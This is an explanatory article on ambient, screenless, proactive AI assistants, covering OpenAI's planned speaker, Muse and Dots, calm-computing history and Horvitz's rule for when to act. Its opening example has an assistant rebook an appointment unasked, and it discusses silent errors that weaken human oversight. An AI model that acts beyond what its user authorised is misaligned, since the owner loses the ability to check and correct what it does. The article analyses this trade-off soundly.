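# Ambient, Screenless AI Assistants: The Design Case and Its Risks for Autonomy and Oversight

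## What is an ambient, screenless AI assistant?

An ambient, screenless AI assistant is a computer program, usually in a small device such as a speaker or a pendant, that senses what is happening around a person and replies by voice instead of on a display. Many versions now in development also act before anyone asks. The idea draws partly on calm technology, a 1990s idea that machines should stay at the edge of attention until someone needs them. In the 2020s, large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, became able to follow ordinary speech and operate other software, so a device with almost no buttons can now do much more than set a timer.

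A man having coffee in his kitchen tells his neighbour that his son's school closes at noon on Thursday, so he will have to pick the boy up. A speaker on the shelf has its microphones on, and the assistant running on it finds a dentist's appointment in the man's calendar for 12:15 that day. It uses the dentist's booking page to move the appointment to a free slot on Friday, waits for a pause in the conversation, and tells him the appointment is now on Friday at 9:30 a.m. The man says "fine".

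This assistant is *ambient* because it senses the man's surroundings or his data continuously or very often, and is available without his opening it like an app. It is *screenless* because the speaker has no display of its own and can only use speech, sound, light, vibration or movement. It is *proactive* because it acted without a request at that moment; a *reactive* assistant would have waited until he told it to move the appointment. It is also an *agent*, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a calendar, a browser or a payment account. The neighbour is a *bystander* because the microphones also picked up his voice, though he neither owns the device nor agreed to its terms.

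The scene went well, at an *interruption cost* of a few seconds of conversation. But suppose the software had mistaken "Thursday" for "Tuesday" and moved a different appointment. The announcement would have sounded just as confident, and the man, half listening, might still have said "fine". A mistake with no visible sign of failure is a *silent error*. Such errors complicate *oversight*, which here means noticing, understanding, correcting and stopping what the assistant does. The man might also have preferred to keep the dentist appointment and ask his sister to fetch the boy, but that option never came up. Missing such options can slightly reduce a person's *autonomy*, their capacity to choose and act on reasons they would endorse, even when nothing goes wrong.

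### Three properties that come apart

Constant sensing, the lack of a screen and proactivity are separate design choices. Sensing concerns what goes into the system, the screen concerns how results come out, and proactivity concerns who starts the exchange. The best-known device of this kind, a speaker that OpenAI is developing, will reportedly have all three features, but products already on sale combine them in different ways.

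| Product | Constant sensing | No screen of its own | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic smart speaker (early Amazon Echo) | Partly: microphones stay on, but only to catch a wake word | Yes | Hardly: timers, alarms and reminders the owner has set |
| Camera glasses (Ray-Ban Meta) | Mostly no: the wearer usually starts a photo, a video or a question | Yes in the basic models; some newer ones have a display in the lens | Mostly no |
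| Recording pendant | Yes: sound, for much of the day | Yes, though the results usually appear in a phone app | Varies: some only summarise afterwards, others send unprompted messages |
| OpenAI's planned speaker | Yes, as reported: camera, microphones, personal data | Yes | Yes, as reported, and increasingly so over time |
| Phone and computer agents (Meta's Muse, OpenAI's Dots) | Of data such as email and calendars, not of the room | No | Yes |

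Muse and Dots are personal agents that work through accounts their owners connect. Parvez (2026), in *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*, notes that they can reach emails, logins and calendar events. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, writes that Dots can complete tasks proactively on a person's computer. At launch, Dots worked through the office chat programs Slack and Microsoft Teams, with texting to follow, according to Capelouto (2026), in *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor*. All of these display text that the owner can reread. An assistant can therefore be proactive and still use a screen, so anyone who argues for a screenless device needs a reason beyond wanting the assistant to take the initiative.

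The comparison also shows two meanings of "sensing". Dots would have picked up the early school closing if the school had emailed about it, but not if someone had mentioned it over coffee. An assistant that reads a calendar and one that listens in a kitchen both count as ambient, but only the second picks up what anyone sitting there says.

Proactivity also varies widely in kind. *OpenAI wants its speaker to feel alive* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how ElliQ, a companion device for older adults that Intuition Robotics first released in 2022, prompts its owner several times a day with jokes or questions. The owner can ignore a badly timed joke, but if an assistant proactively rebooks a dentist appointment and gets it wrong, the owner has to make a phone call to undo it.

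### From the microphone to the spoken sentence

Most devices sense a room through several microphones set slightly apart, so that software can compare when a sound reaches each one and favour a voice at the table over the dishwasher behind it. A camera adds information that sound can miss, such as who is in the room or whether someone has fallen asleep on the sofa. *OpenAI硬件路线图曝光* (张, 2026), a Chinese analysis of OpenAI's hardware plans, treats the camera as the main break with older smart speakers. It argues that those speakers had only microphones, so they could not detect what was happening in a room until somebody spoke, and had to wait for a wake word. With a camera, an assistant might be able to act unprompted without harassing people, but the household must first agree to let a machine that moves by itself keep watching their home. The argument is persuasive for things that happen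 in a room, but less so for appointments and errands, where Muse and Dots get their context from email and calendars without a camera.

Running a large model on every second of household sound would be slow and expensive, so a simpler filter sits in front of it. In a classic smart speaker, the filter is a small neural network on the device's own chip. It scores how closely the last moment or so of audio resembles a wake word such as "Alexa", and the device overwrites the audio if the score stays below a threshold. Engineers have to set the threshold low enough that the speaker responds to its owner but high enough that a television advertisement doesn't trigger it. A proactive device needs a broader filter, usually called event detection, which looks for things like talk of a plan, a person entering the room or a new message from the school. Without a wake word, the software has to infer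 from the content that something matters, so more of what people say has to get past the filter or be analyzed on the device.

The input that gets through goes to the main model. Some systems first turn speech into text for a language model, while others use a model that takes in and produces sound directly. Running the model on the device keeps the data at home and avoids a round trip over the network, but the chip in a battery-powered speaker limits the model's size. A model in the company's data centre can be far larger, but this adds some delay and sends the household's data away. Many products split the work between the device and the data centre. Dots rely mostly on the cloud. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) describes them as running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model, each with its own cloud computer.

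Memory is a separate part because a language model does not by itself retain information from one conversation to the next. Surrounding software keeps notes about the man's son, the son's school and the dentist, and adds them to the model's input when they seem relevant. With these notes, the assistant can connect "the school closes at noon" to the son's school and identify a clash in Thursday's diary. A wrong note does more harm than a misheard word because it continues to affect decisions until somebody finds and deletes it.

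The assistant next needs access to the owner's accounts. The owner signs in once, and the calendar or email service issues a digital key that lets the assistant read information, change it, or both. Reading a calendar and changing it are different permissions, though a person setting up a new gadget may well grant them together. A misheard word has no effect outside the home until the assistant uses the key to act on it. If the assistant moves a dentist appointment by mistake, for example, the receptionist may give the old slot to someone else.

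Output is the last step and the only one the man in the kitchen notices. The speaker gave him one spoken sentence, which he couldn't look back at. A screen could have shown him the old time beside the new one, with a button to reverse the change.

The more stages in this chain, the more chances there are for an action to go wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six stages works correctly 98 per cent of the time and that their failures are independent. All six would then work correctly about 89 per cent of the time (0.98 to the sixth power), so roughly one action in nine would go wrong somewhere. Real stages are not independent. A good model can catch an earlier error by noticing that a sentence makes no sense, but it can also build a fluent and plausible plan on that error.

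### OpenAI's planned speaker

The product that comes closest to combining all three properties is not yet on sale. In 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, bought io, the hardware start-up of former Apple design chief Jony Ive, for $6.5 billion. Most of what the public knows about the resulting device comes from Bloomberg reports based on leaks from people familiar with the project, not on published specifications.

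Bloomberg's July 2026 account, which Quiroz-Gutierrez relays, describes OpenAI's device as a screenless speaker that controls home appliances, plays media, responds to messages and answers questions through ChatGPT. It is supposed to become more personalised and proactive as it draws on information such as the owner's email. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, cites the same reporting and adds that the device has a camera and other sensors, a rechargeable battery so that people can carry it between rooms, and mechanical parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. People inside OpenAI apparently see it as a computer built for AI and do not call it a speaker.

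In August, TechSpot's *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker* (2026) repeated Bloomberg's description of a metal doughnut about the size of a hockey puck, with lights that come on when it is listening and parts that move when it responds. The device was expected to cost $300 to $400 and launch sometime in 2027. That price is higher than the $200 to $300 that The Information, a technology news site, reported in February, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026).

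These reports agree that the device would have a camera and no display. They are vaguest about how proactive it would be. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, writes only that the device may use its cameras, sensors and personal data to become more proactive. The leaks don't indicate how often it would speak unprompted, or whether it would rebook a dentist appointment without asking first.

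With less than four weeks left in 2026, OpenAI does not seem to have unveiled the speaker yet. In January its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company was "on track" to show its first device in the second half of the year (Axios, *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026*, 2026). In July, *OpenAI hardware timeline reportedly unchanged after Apple trade secret theft lawsuit* (Mendes, 2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the plan had not changed and that sales would follow in 2027. A mid-October Bloomberg story, reprinted by Claims Journal as *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026), still describes the speaker as a future product and quotes an October court filing in which OpenAI says it "is developing a new family of devices".

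In July Apple sued OpenAI, its hardware chief and a former iPhone engineer, accusing them of extracting confidential information about product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers. OpenAI denies it and argues that Apple is trying to stop staff from leaving for a competitor. At a hearing on 14 October Judge Edward Davila said he was "highly likely" to bar the use of Apple's information. Hours earlier OpenAI had alleged that an employee who later returned to Apple had sent more than a hundred confidential files to personal accounts; Apple says it found no evidence for this. Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, then reported that OpenAI had agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to collect forensic images of 14 employees' devices. The trial will not begin until July 2027, according to AppleInsider's *Apple and OpenAI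 won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027* (2026), by which time the speaker may already be in shops. The case could delay the device or change how OpenAI makes it, but it has no bearing on whether a screenless assistant is a good idea.

OpenAI is reportedly also developing a smartphone, which could arrive as soon as 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026). The company's plans therefore do not appear to depend on screens disappearing.

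### How many people use such products

Among the agents, Muse has the clearest numbers. Meta released it on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's chart of free apps, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). On 21 October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts, as the broadcaster CNA reported in *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That is fast growth for six weeks, though it doesn't show how many people rely on Muse every day.

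There is no comparable count for Dots. OpenAI introduced them on 29 September, at an event where voice commands failed during the live demonstration, and at first offered them only with its more expensive subscriptions. On 2 December it opened them to people paying $20 a month. Many more people can now use Dots, but it is unclear how many will give Dots access to their email.

EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that makes Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with Meta, reported selling more than seven million pairs of AI glasses in 2025, despite privacy disputes over their cameras. Most of those glasses have no display, and they are mostly reactive, responding when the wearer asks or presses a button. Muse is proactive but uses a screen. Millions of people have therefore adopted an assistant that is either screenless or proactive, but neither figure measures demand for a device that listens all day,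 has no screen and acts unasked. The Humane AI Pin, a wearable advertised in 2024 as an alternative to the smartphone, came nearer to that combination than most, but HP shut it down after buying the company.

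## Why prefer an assistant without a screen?

Advocates of screenless assistants start from a familiar complaint. Someone picks up a phone to check the time of a dentist appointment and puts it down twenty minutes later, having read two group chats and some football news but not the calendar. The advocates rarely set out their case in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Screens capture attention, and people would be better off looking at them less.
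2. Much of what people do on a phone is clerical work, such as sorting email and moving appointments, which they could delegate.
3. An assistant that already knows the context needs fewer instructions.
4. Spoken help reaches people whose hands or eyes are busy, and people who cannot easily use a screen.
5. Therefore, help that is already there is better than a tool that one has to open.

The conclusion contains nothing about screens, so someone could accept all five lines and still want a display. It therefore matters both whether each premise is true and whether it is a reason to remove the screen or only a reason to build an assistant that senses more or takes the initiative.

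### From Xerox PARC to a cabin by a lake

The oldest part of the case comes from Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at the Xerox PARC research centre. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), he wrote that "the most profound technologies are those that disappear". He gave the example of writing, since people take in a street sign without noticing that they are reading. He wanted computers to become as unobtrusive, so that people could think about the task rather than the tool. He also noted that a walk in the woods offers more information than any computer system, yet people find the woods relaxing and computers frustrating.

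Weiser, though, wanted hundreds of computers in every room, most of them for displaying things. His group built "tabs" the size of a sticky note, "pads" the size of a sheet of paper and "boards" the size of a blackboard. *The origins of ubiquitous computing research at PARC in the late 1980s* (Weiser, Gold and Brown) traces the work to a 1987 proposal for wall-sized flat displays. Weiser's 1991 essay follows an imaginary woman called Sal through her day, and the only machine that talks to her is an alarm clock. When it senses her stirring, it asks "coffee?", and it can recognise only "yes" and "no" as answers.

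Weiser and Brown (1996), in *The Coming Age of Calm Technology*, turned this into a theory of attention. A driver keeps the road at the centre of attention and the engine at the periphery, until the engine makes an odd noise. A calm technology moves easily between the two. Their best-known example is the Dangling String, eight feet of plastic that the artist Natalie Jeremijenko hung from a small motor in an office ceiling. Each bit of data on the office network made the motor twitch, so a busy network set the string whirling, and people in nearby offices could hear it without looking up. The string had no screen and ran all day, but it never addressed anyone. Weiser and Brown wrote that "the individual, not the environment, must be in charge" of moving things from periphery to centre. A proactive speaker breaks that rule whenever it speaks, because software has then decided what the person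 should attend to.

Weiser considered talking assistants and rejected them. *The World is Not a Desktop* (Weiser, 1993) names the intelligent agent and the *Star Trek* voice computer as wrong models for the future, because a computer he had to talk to was "too much the center of attention". He spent most of his life with other people and wanted to talk to them. *Open House* (Weiser, 1996) describes his onstage argument with Nicholas Negroponte of the MIT Media Lab, who imagined agents answering people's every need. An actor dressed as a butler illustrated the idea, and Weiser found him fun up to a point but distracting. Weiser preferred an alarm that plays an urgent tune before an early meeting and quiet music on a free morning. The tune gives the sleeper information, but she draws her own conclusion, since she may know that the early meeting will be easy.

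Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jony Ive also promised calm when they discussed their planned device in a joint interview in November 2025. Altman said that using current devices felt like walking through Times Square, while using the new one would feel like sitting in a beautiful cabin by a lake, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's first device is iPhone-level revolutionary*. The device would learn enough about its owner's whole life to filter things out and judge when to ask for input. Axios' *Jony Ive, Sam Altman* (2025) quotes Ive as wanting products that people use "almost without thought", which resembles Weiser's thinking. Altman added that AI can do so much for a person that "so much can fall away". In other words, the device can be simple because the software handles the tasks. Altman does not reject screens altogether, however. In the same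 interview he named the iPhone as the one product he loves, as 9to5Mac's *Jony Ive and Sam Altman have first prototype of mysterious AI hardware* reports.

The object itself is less like what Weiser had in mind. Altman recalled Ive saying they would know the design was right when people wanted to lick it or take a bite out of it. Weiser doubted that a computer interface should be attractive, because attractive things draw attention. The speaker Constantin describes has moving parts and is meant to seem alive, and Kanchwala's *OpenAI's First Hardware Device By Jony Ive To Be A Screenless Speaker* calls it a humanlike home companion. A moving device can still be calm, since office workers soon got used to the Dangling String. But a machine that moves to seem alive is much closer to Negroponte's butler.

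OpenAI's defenders could fairly reply that Weiser was judging the computers of 1993. He complained that talking to one would have meant using a programming language, and said he would start to believe in voice computers, for limited uses, once he could email a computer and it could work out what he meant. Computers can now do that. Takayama (2017) also argues that many readers miss Weiser's main concern, which was what it would be like to live among so many computers. By that standard, a talking speaker could count as calm if the household found it restful. But his other objection still holds, because the assistant had to wait for a gap while the man in the kitchen talked to his neighbour.

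### Is it the screen that distracts?

Removing the display is a good remedy for the harm phones do only if the display causes it. Altman blamed flashing lights, and most phone owners would probably agree, but phones also have notifications, and apps whose makers earn more from advertising the longer people look.

Research on students points more to notifications. *Children, Cell Phones, and Reading Comprehension* describes a French study in which students who received more notifications had poorer focused attention, while total screen time made no such difference. In an American study, 221 students reported more inattention and hyperactivity when their alerts were on than when they were off. However, the students also put their phones away while alerts were off, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference, and the results are self-reported. Children may also react differently from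 students. The paper's own experiment on children's reading could not settle this, because each test lasted only seven minutes and few notifications arrived.

A phone may distract people even when nobody touches it. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* reviews experiments in which people did worse on tests of attention and memory with a phone nearby, and others that found no effect or inconsistent effects. If the effect is real, the distraction would come from what might be waiting on the phone rather than from using its screen, and a speaker that holds the same messages might distract people too.

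Trials in which people cut back on phone use are more encouraging for Altman. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* describes a German experiment that randomly assigned people to give up their smartphones for a week, use them an hour less each day, or carry on as usual. Both changes improved life satisfaction and reduced depression and anxiety. Four months later, the benefits were stronger and steadier among those who had only cut down, although the researchers relied on participants' own estimates of their phone use. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes* (Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues, 2025) describes the results of attempts to change social media use as mixed, particularly for people whose phone use is already a problem. None of this work gave people a talking device in place of a phone, but it suggests that using a phone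 somewhat less can help, and a screenless assistant might be one way to do that.

Even if a talking device interrupts less often than a phone, each interruption could well be worse. People can finish a sentence before reading a text message, but everyone in the room has to listen when a speaker talks or miss what it says. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* cites an experiment in which interruptions as short as 2.8 seconds disrupted people's concentration and increased their errors on a task with a fixed sequence of steps. It takes about that long to say "Your dentist appointment is now on Friday at 9:30."

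The device would therefore have to interrupt much less often than a phone. Suppose a phone buzzes 60 times a day and one spoken interruption disrupts concentration as much as four buzzes. The speaker is then less disruptive if it speaks fewer than 15 times a day. An assistant that chose well could easily manage that, and Outlook Business' *OpenAI Teases Pocket-Sized, 'Screenless' AI Device Co-Designed with Jony Ive, Launches Prototype* reports Altman's view that the device must know when to act and when to stay silent. However, the same filter on a phone could cut the 60 buzzes to 15, with a quarter of the disruption of 15 spoken interruptions. The benefit comes from the rule for deciding when to interrupt, which can run on a device with or without a screen.

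Removing the screen has one advantage that a filter can't copy. A person who picks up a phone to read one useful message also sees everything else on it, which is how the search for a dentist appointment ended in football news. A speaker has no endless feed of videos to scroll through, though its maker could still write software that keeps the owner chatting. The advantage holds only if the owner leaves the phone in another room. A household that buys a speaker and keeps using its phones as before has added another source of interruptions.

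### Handing over the clerical work

M.G. Siegler, whom *The Economist* calls "an investor and blogger", makes an enthusiastic case for delegation in *Profoundly Proactive* (2026). He observes that most people have no idea what to do with a powerful assistant. Because they could ask for anything, they may feel overwhelmed and ask for nothing, or try one trick they heard about from a friend and then stop. An assistant that acts without being asked solves this by showing people what it can do. Siegler's agents remind him to answer messages by a stated deadline and find old emails that would have taken him many minutes to dig out. He could do most of this himself, but it is tedious, so he puts it off, sometimes until it is too late. He argues that saving even five minutes per task soon adds up.

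He also recognizes that too many nudges will annoy people and that suggestions may seem creepy if they reveal how much the software knows. He thinks Muse and Dots have struck a good balance so far. His optimism calls for a little caution, because technology investors tend to do well when a new kind of product catches on, and he is one keen early user whose habits may not be typical. Still, the blank page is a real problem, and a screenless assistant needs proactivity more than a phone does because it has no menus or icons to offer hints.

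The saving of five minutes per task also leaves out the time spent checking and repairing the assistant's work. Suppose that checking takes one minute, and that one task in ten goes wrong and takes 20 minutes to repair. The average saving is then 5 − 1 − (0.1 × 20) = 2 minutes. A screen can reduce both checking and repair time by making changes easier to review and undo. Much phone use also isn't clerical, and people don't want to delegate activities like watching a film or gossiping with a sister.

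*Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts from two conference debates that covered much of this question. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended *direct manipulation*, his term for interfaces in which people see the things they are working on, act on them by pointing, get a response within a tenth of a second and can reverse each step. He showed a chart of 4,700 young offenders, plotted by age and by how long officials had taken to decide on a treatment plan. Some odd lines looked like a software bug, but when the team clicked on them, they turned out to be drug arrests from one county on one day. Shneiderman doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate everything people notice this way. But his main concern was responsibility. He thought that people take responsibility for the result when they can see and predict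 what a system does, and that talk of intelligent agents encourages them to blame the computer.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab replied that people had too much to keep track of and that they delegate when overloaded. Her agents learned a user's habits, kept running while the user did other things, and took the initiative. One of her group's systems, Kasbah, sold second-hand goods. A student could tell an agent to ask $12 for a CD, accept no less than $9 and hold out for most of two months, and the agent would haggle within those limits. Maes rejected the objection that a good enough interface would make agents unnecessary. She said she would still want a mechanic to repair her car even if the engine had a perfect interface. She accepted that she would never learn about cars that way, but she preferred to learn about other things, and she did not mind giving up control of the details if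 someone did the job reasonably well.

The example of the mechanic is a good answer to Shneiderman, and the popularity of Muse suggests that many people agree with it. But Maes wanted agents to complement a visible interface, not replace it, and said that users must be able to bypass the agent. She also deliberately chose tasks in which mistakes did little harm, such as recommending a web page, whereas a mistake in moving an appointment matters more. Shneiderman accepted adaptive software working out of sight beneath an interface that people could see and control. Two years later, Eric Horvitz took a similar approach, proposing principles for coupling automation with direct manipulation.

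Maes and Shneiderman came closest to agreement on speech, which both would have used mostly when the hands or eyes are busy. Maes had never used it in her research, mainly because the systems often failed to understand her accent, a problem modern systems have largely overcome. Shneiderman objected that speaking uses the same short-term memory people need for solving a problem, while pointing interferes less. Better software doesn't remove that difficulty, although an assistant that needs only a "yes" puts less strain on memory than one that needs detailed commands.

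### How much context is enough?

An assistant with access to context clearly needs fewer instructions. Without that context, the man in the kitchen would have had to explain which son, school and appointment he meant. Weiser noted that a computer could adapt usefully, without artificial intelligence, if it could merely detect which room it was in. Altman's ambitions go much further. In the interview that Axios covered, he described a device that could know everything a person has ever thought about, read or said.

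Yvonne Rogers, a researcher in human-computer interaction, thought the whole approach was mistaken. In *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing* (2006), she reviewed fifteen years of attempts to build helpful environments and found the results meagre. One IBM project, BlueEyes, aimed to make computers that could "see" and "feel" as people do, and its listed achievements included a television that switched on when someone made eye contact with it. Rogers imagined a reader glancing up from a book and setting it off. She thought such systems fell short because what people do, and why, varies too much from day to day for a computer to predict what they want at a given moment. Studies of people ranging from patients with Alzheimer's disease to busy professionals had found their daily lives far more subtle than the engineers' models allowed.

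She also asked whether anyone should want such help. Sal reminded her of a Victorian aristocrat with a staff of invisible servants, and she worried that people who relied on their surroundings to remember and plan for them might get worse at both. She wanted "proactive people" instead of proactive computing. In two of her examples, the technology sensed its surroundings but left the thinking to people. The WaterBot device chimed when someone turned off a tap, to get households talking about how much water they used. In Ambient Wood, children explored a woodland with devices that let them hear natural processes that are normally inaudible.

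Her first objection is now partly out of date. A language model that spots the conflict in the man's Thursday schedule does much more than a television that responds to a stare. But this works best for facts that someone has written down or said aloud. If the man has a toothache and has told nobody, the assistant can't tell from his calendar how much he wants to keep the appointment.

Maes's mechanic is a good reply to Rogers's second objection. Few people want filling in a booking form to be engaging, and a person who never has to do it has more time to explore a wood. Rogers drew her examples mostly from learning, play, science and changing habits, where doing the thing oneself is much of the point. Cases in between, such as planning a holiday or choosing a present, are harder because the tedious and enjoyable parts are difficult to separate.

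None of this depends on the lack of a screen. A phone also has microphones, cameras and connected accounts. A speaker in the kitchen may pick up more than a phone in a coat pocket, but it would pick up just as much if it had a display.

### Busy hands and eyes

Even the sceptics accept that spoken help is useful when people cannot look at or touch a screen. Someone kneading dough, for example, can ask for the next step of a recipe. Rogers describes an early system, comMotion, that gave people a spoken reminder when they drove or cycled past a shop that sold groceries they needed. Another system, Cyber Crumbs, read out directions and warned of obstacles inside a building for people who were losing their sight and might have found a display nearly useless.

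These examples show the value of adding a voice, but a phone with earphones can also provide one. Sometimes the display is what helps. Cook's Collage, another system that Rogers mentions, showed people with memory loss a strip of recent pictures of their own cooking, because after a distraction they might forget whether they had already added an ingredient. A spoken reminder, like all speech, would not have stayed available to check. Blind users don't always prefer speech, either. Shneiderman pointed out that some strongly supported direct manipulation because they were good at navigating by position and movement. A device with no display also serves deaf people badly unless it can communicate without sound.

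Leaving out the screen also saves power, which is useful in a device as small as a pendant. Weiser expected the processor in a portable computer to need only a few per cent of the power its display used, so a wearable without a display can be lighter or run for longer. These advantages matter much less for a speaker that usually sits on a kitchen shelf.

### What supports removing the screen

Only the first premise, about attention, gives a direct reason to remove the display, and it applies to people who would otherwise drift from a useful message into a feed. The evidence against notifications mainly supports sending fewer of them. The case for delegation, including Siegler's answer to the blank page, supports making the assistant proactive, and the value of context supports giving it sensors. Busy hands and eyes are a reason to add voice, but the screen can remain an option for anyone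 who can use it. A fair test of Altman's lake cabin claim would give two groups the same assistant, with the same rule for interrupting, but give only one group a display.

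## How does a proactive assistant decide when to speak or act?

A proactive assistant must judge, many times an hour, whether a person wants help. It can interrupt someone who needed nothing, or stay silent while someone makes a mistake. Eric Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) provides the classic method for weighing these two errors, which treats each intervention as a decision made under uncertainty about what the user wants. The method applies with or without a screen, although the lack of a screen changes some of the values used in it.

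### Horvitz's rule

Horvitz was working on LookOut, a Microsoft program that read each email a person opened and estimated the probability that they would want to add something to their calendar. He began with four possible outcomes, because the person either wants help or doesn't, and the program either acts or doesn't. Each outcome has a *utility*, a number for how good it is for the person.

Let p be the probability that the person wants help. Only two differences between the utilities matter. The benefit, B, is how much better off the person is when wanted help arrives than when it fails to arrive. The cost, C, is how much worse off they are when unwanted help arrives than when the program leaves them alone. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains B with probability p and loses C with probability 1 − p:

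expected gain from acting = pB − (1 − p)C

This is positive when pB is greater than C − pC. Adding pC to both sides gives p(B + C) > C, so the program should intervene when

p > C / (C + B)

Horvitz draws the threshold as the point where two lines cross on a graph, but the formula follows directly from his equations.

Suppose an unwanted interruption does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, so that C = 3 and B = 1. The threshold is then 0.75. At p = 0.8 the expected gain is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, so the program should act. At p = 0.7 it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the program should keep quiet, even though it is probably right about what the person wants.

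The threshold for offering help also depends on the situation. Horvitz notes that unwanted help is more disruptive when someone is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help does more harm when someone is in a rush, which lowers it. He adds that a larger screen can make a needless suggestion less disruptive, because the suggestion is less likely to cover what the person is looking at. A screenless assistant can't put a spoken suggestion off to the side, so its unwanted suggestions are probably more disruptive, and it should need stronger evidence before it speaks.

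The same evidence can also justify a remark but not an action. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that the man in the kitchen wants help with his clash on Thursday. If he doesn't, hearing about it wastes a few seconds, but moving the appointment could lose him a slot he meant to keep. If C is nine times B for moving the appointment, the threshold is 90 per cent, so the assistant should only mention the clash.

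### Asking first

Horvitz's third option is to ask the person what they want. Asking is less useful than helping immediately when the person wants help, because they have to answer first, but it does less harm when they don't want help. The figures below keep C = 3 and B = 1 and add invented values for asking.

| | The person wants help | The person does not |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
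| Ask | +0.7 | −0.3 |
| Act | +1 | −3 |

Asking has an expected value of 0.7p − 0.3(1 − p), or p − 0.3, so it is better than silence when p exceeds 0.3. Acting has an expected value of p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is better than asking only when p exceeds 0.9. The program should therefore stay silent below 0.3, ask between 0.3 and 0.9, and act above 0.9. The option to ask makes the program silent less often, but it also raises the threshold for acting from 0.75 to 0.9, because asking is better than acting between those values.

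When LookOut estimated a high probability that the user wanted an appointment, it prepared one and announced it. When the probability was lower, an animated character asked whether the user wanted one. If nobody answered, the character made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. The character waited longer for an answer if the program estimated that help was likely to be welcome, or if it detected the user saying "hmmm". If the email didn't make the day clear, LookOut opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user.

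Horvitz also distinguished between wanting help and being ready for it. He timed how long people read a message before opening the calendar and found that they took longer with longer messages, up to a point. LookOut used that pattern to decide how long to wait before offering help. The kitchen assistant has a similar timing problem when it waits for a gap in the conversation.

Someone has to choose values for C and B, which is hard because few people could say how many missed reminders are as bad as one needless interruption. LookOut came with default values, which users could change, and it also let them set the two thresholds directly. But any threshold implies such a comparison, even if its designer never thought about it. A threshold of 0.75, for example, implies that an unwanted intervention is three times as bad as a wanted one is good.

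### The steps in a current system

Newer assistants still have to make Horvitz's decision, but they split it among several pieces of software. Roughly, the software infers a need, chooses the moment and the content, and decides whether to stay silent, give a hint, ask a question or act.

To infer a need, many systems put a lightweight filter in front of a larger model, much as a smart speaker does with its wake word. *AI for Service* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes Alpha-Service, a system for AI glasses whose filter is a small model that runs continuously on the wearer's video. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division in hardware, with a low-power chip that monitors for events while the main processor sleeps. This saves battery, but the larger model cannot catch a need that the filter misses.

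*Proactive Computing* (Lee, 2026) describes a system as incomplete if it can predict what a person will need but can't decide whether to act on the prediction. *Plan, Watch, Recover* (Kundu, Shrivastava et al., 2026) uses one model to plan and another to decide when to interrupt. If a wearer asks for help making an espresso, the planner writes out the steps and lists what the camera should see when each one is finished. The second model receives two video frames per second, compares them with that list, and outputs either silence or an interruption. The planner runs again only after an interruption, which reduces computation, but if the second model overlooks a mistake, the plan also stays out of date.

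To work out what to say, Alpha-Service can search the web and look up earlier conversations. It then shortens the result to an instruction that suits speech. It helps to do this before finally deciding whether to speak, because the value of an interruption depends on what the assistant has to offer. If the dentist has no free slot until March, the man in the kitchen may still want to hear about the clash, but he has less reason to want the appointment moved.

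Last, the assistant must decide how far to go. It could say nothing if the man has already mentioned the clash, give him a hint ("The dentist is at 12:15 on Thursday"), ask whether to look for another time, or rebook without asking. *ProcAgent* (2026), a system that guides people through physical tasks, is silent by default. When the camera confirms a valid step, the software just records the progress. It intervenes only when the person seems to have departed from the procedure, and if the camera's evidence conflicts with the expected order of steps, the user makes the final decision.

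### What a language model replaces

LookOut used a text classifier to calculate p, then compared p with a threshold. Horvitz's group first trained the classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to a calendar. In many current systems, one large model takes in the images, the conversation and some instructions, and outputs either a marker for silence or the words to speak. Nobody sets p, C or B, so any balance between them comes from the model's training examples and instructions.

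This helps because LookOut looked only for dates and meetings in emails, and could not have detected the clash on Thursday from a chat over coffee. But the designer can no longer directly set how readily the assistant interrupts. Adding "interrupt only if it is important" to the instructions will probably make it interrupt less, but by an unknown amount. And when it interrupts at a bad moment, it is hard to tell whether the model wrongly predicted what the person wanted or gave too little weight to the disturbance.

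The hidden threshold can also shift unexpectedly. Kundu and colleagues tested how often models spoke up when people in videos departed from the correct procedure. Without a plan, Claude Opus 4.6 caught 72.1 per cent of these departures. With a written plan, which should have made mistakes easier to spot, it caught only 28.4 per cent. The researchers attribute the drop to plans making models more likely to stay silent. GPT-5.2 caught 99.2 per cent without a plan, but only because it interrupted almost constantly. Better prompts may not solve the problem, since *Pro²Assist* (2026) found that common prompting techniques improved proactive assistance by only 3 to 5 per cent.

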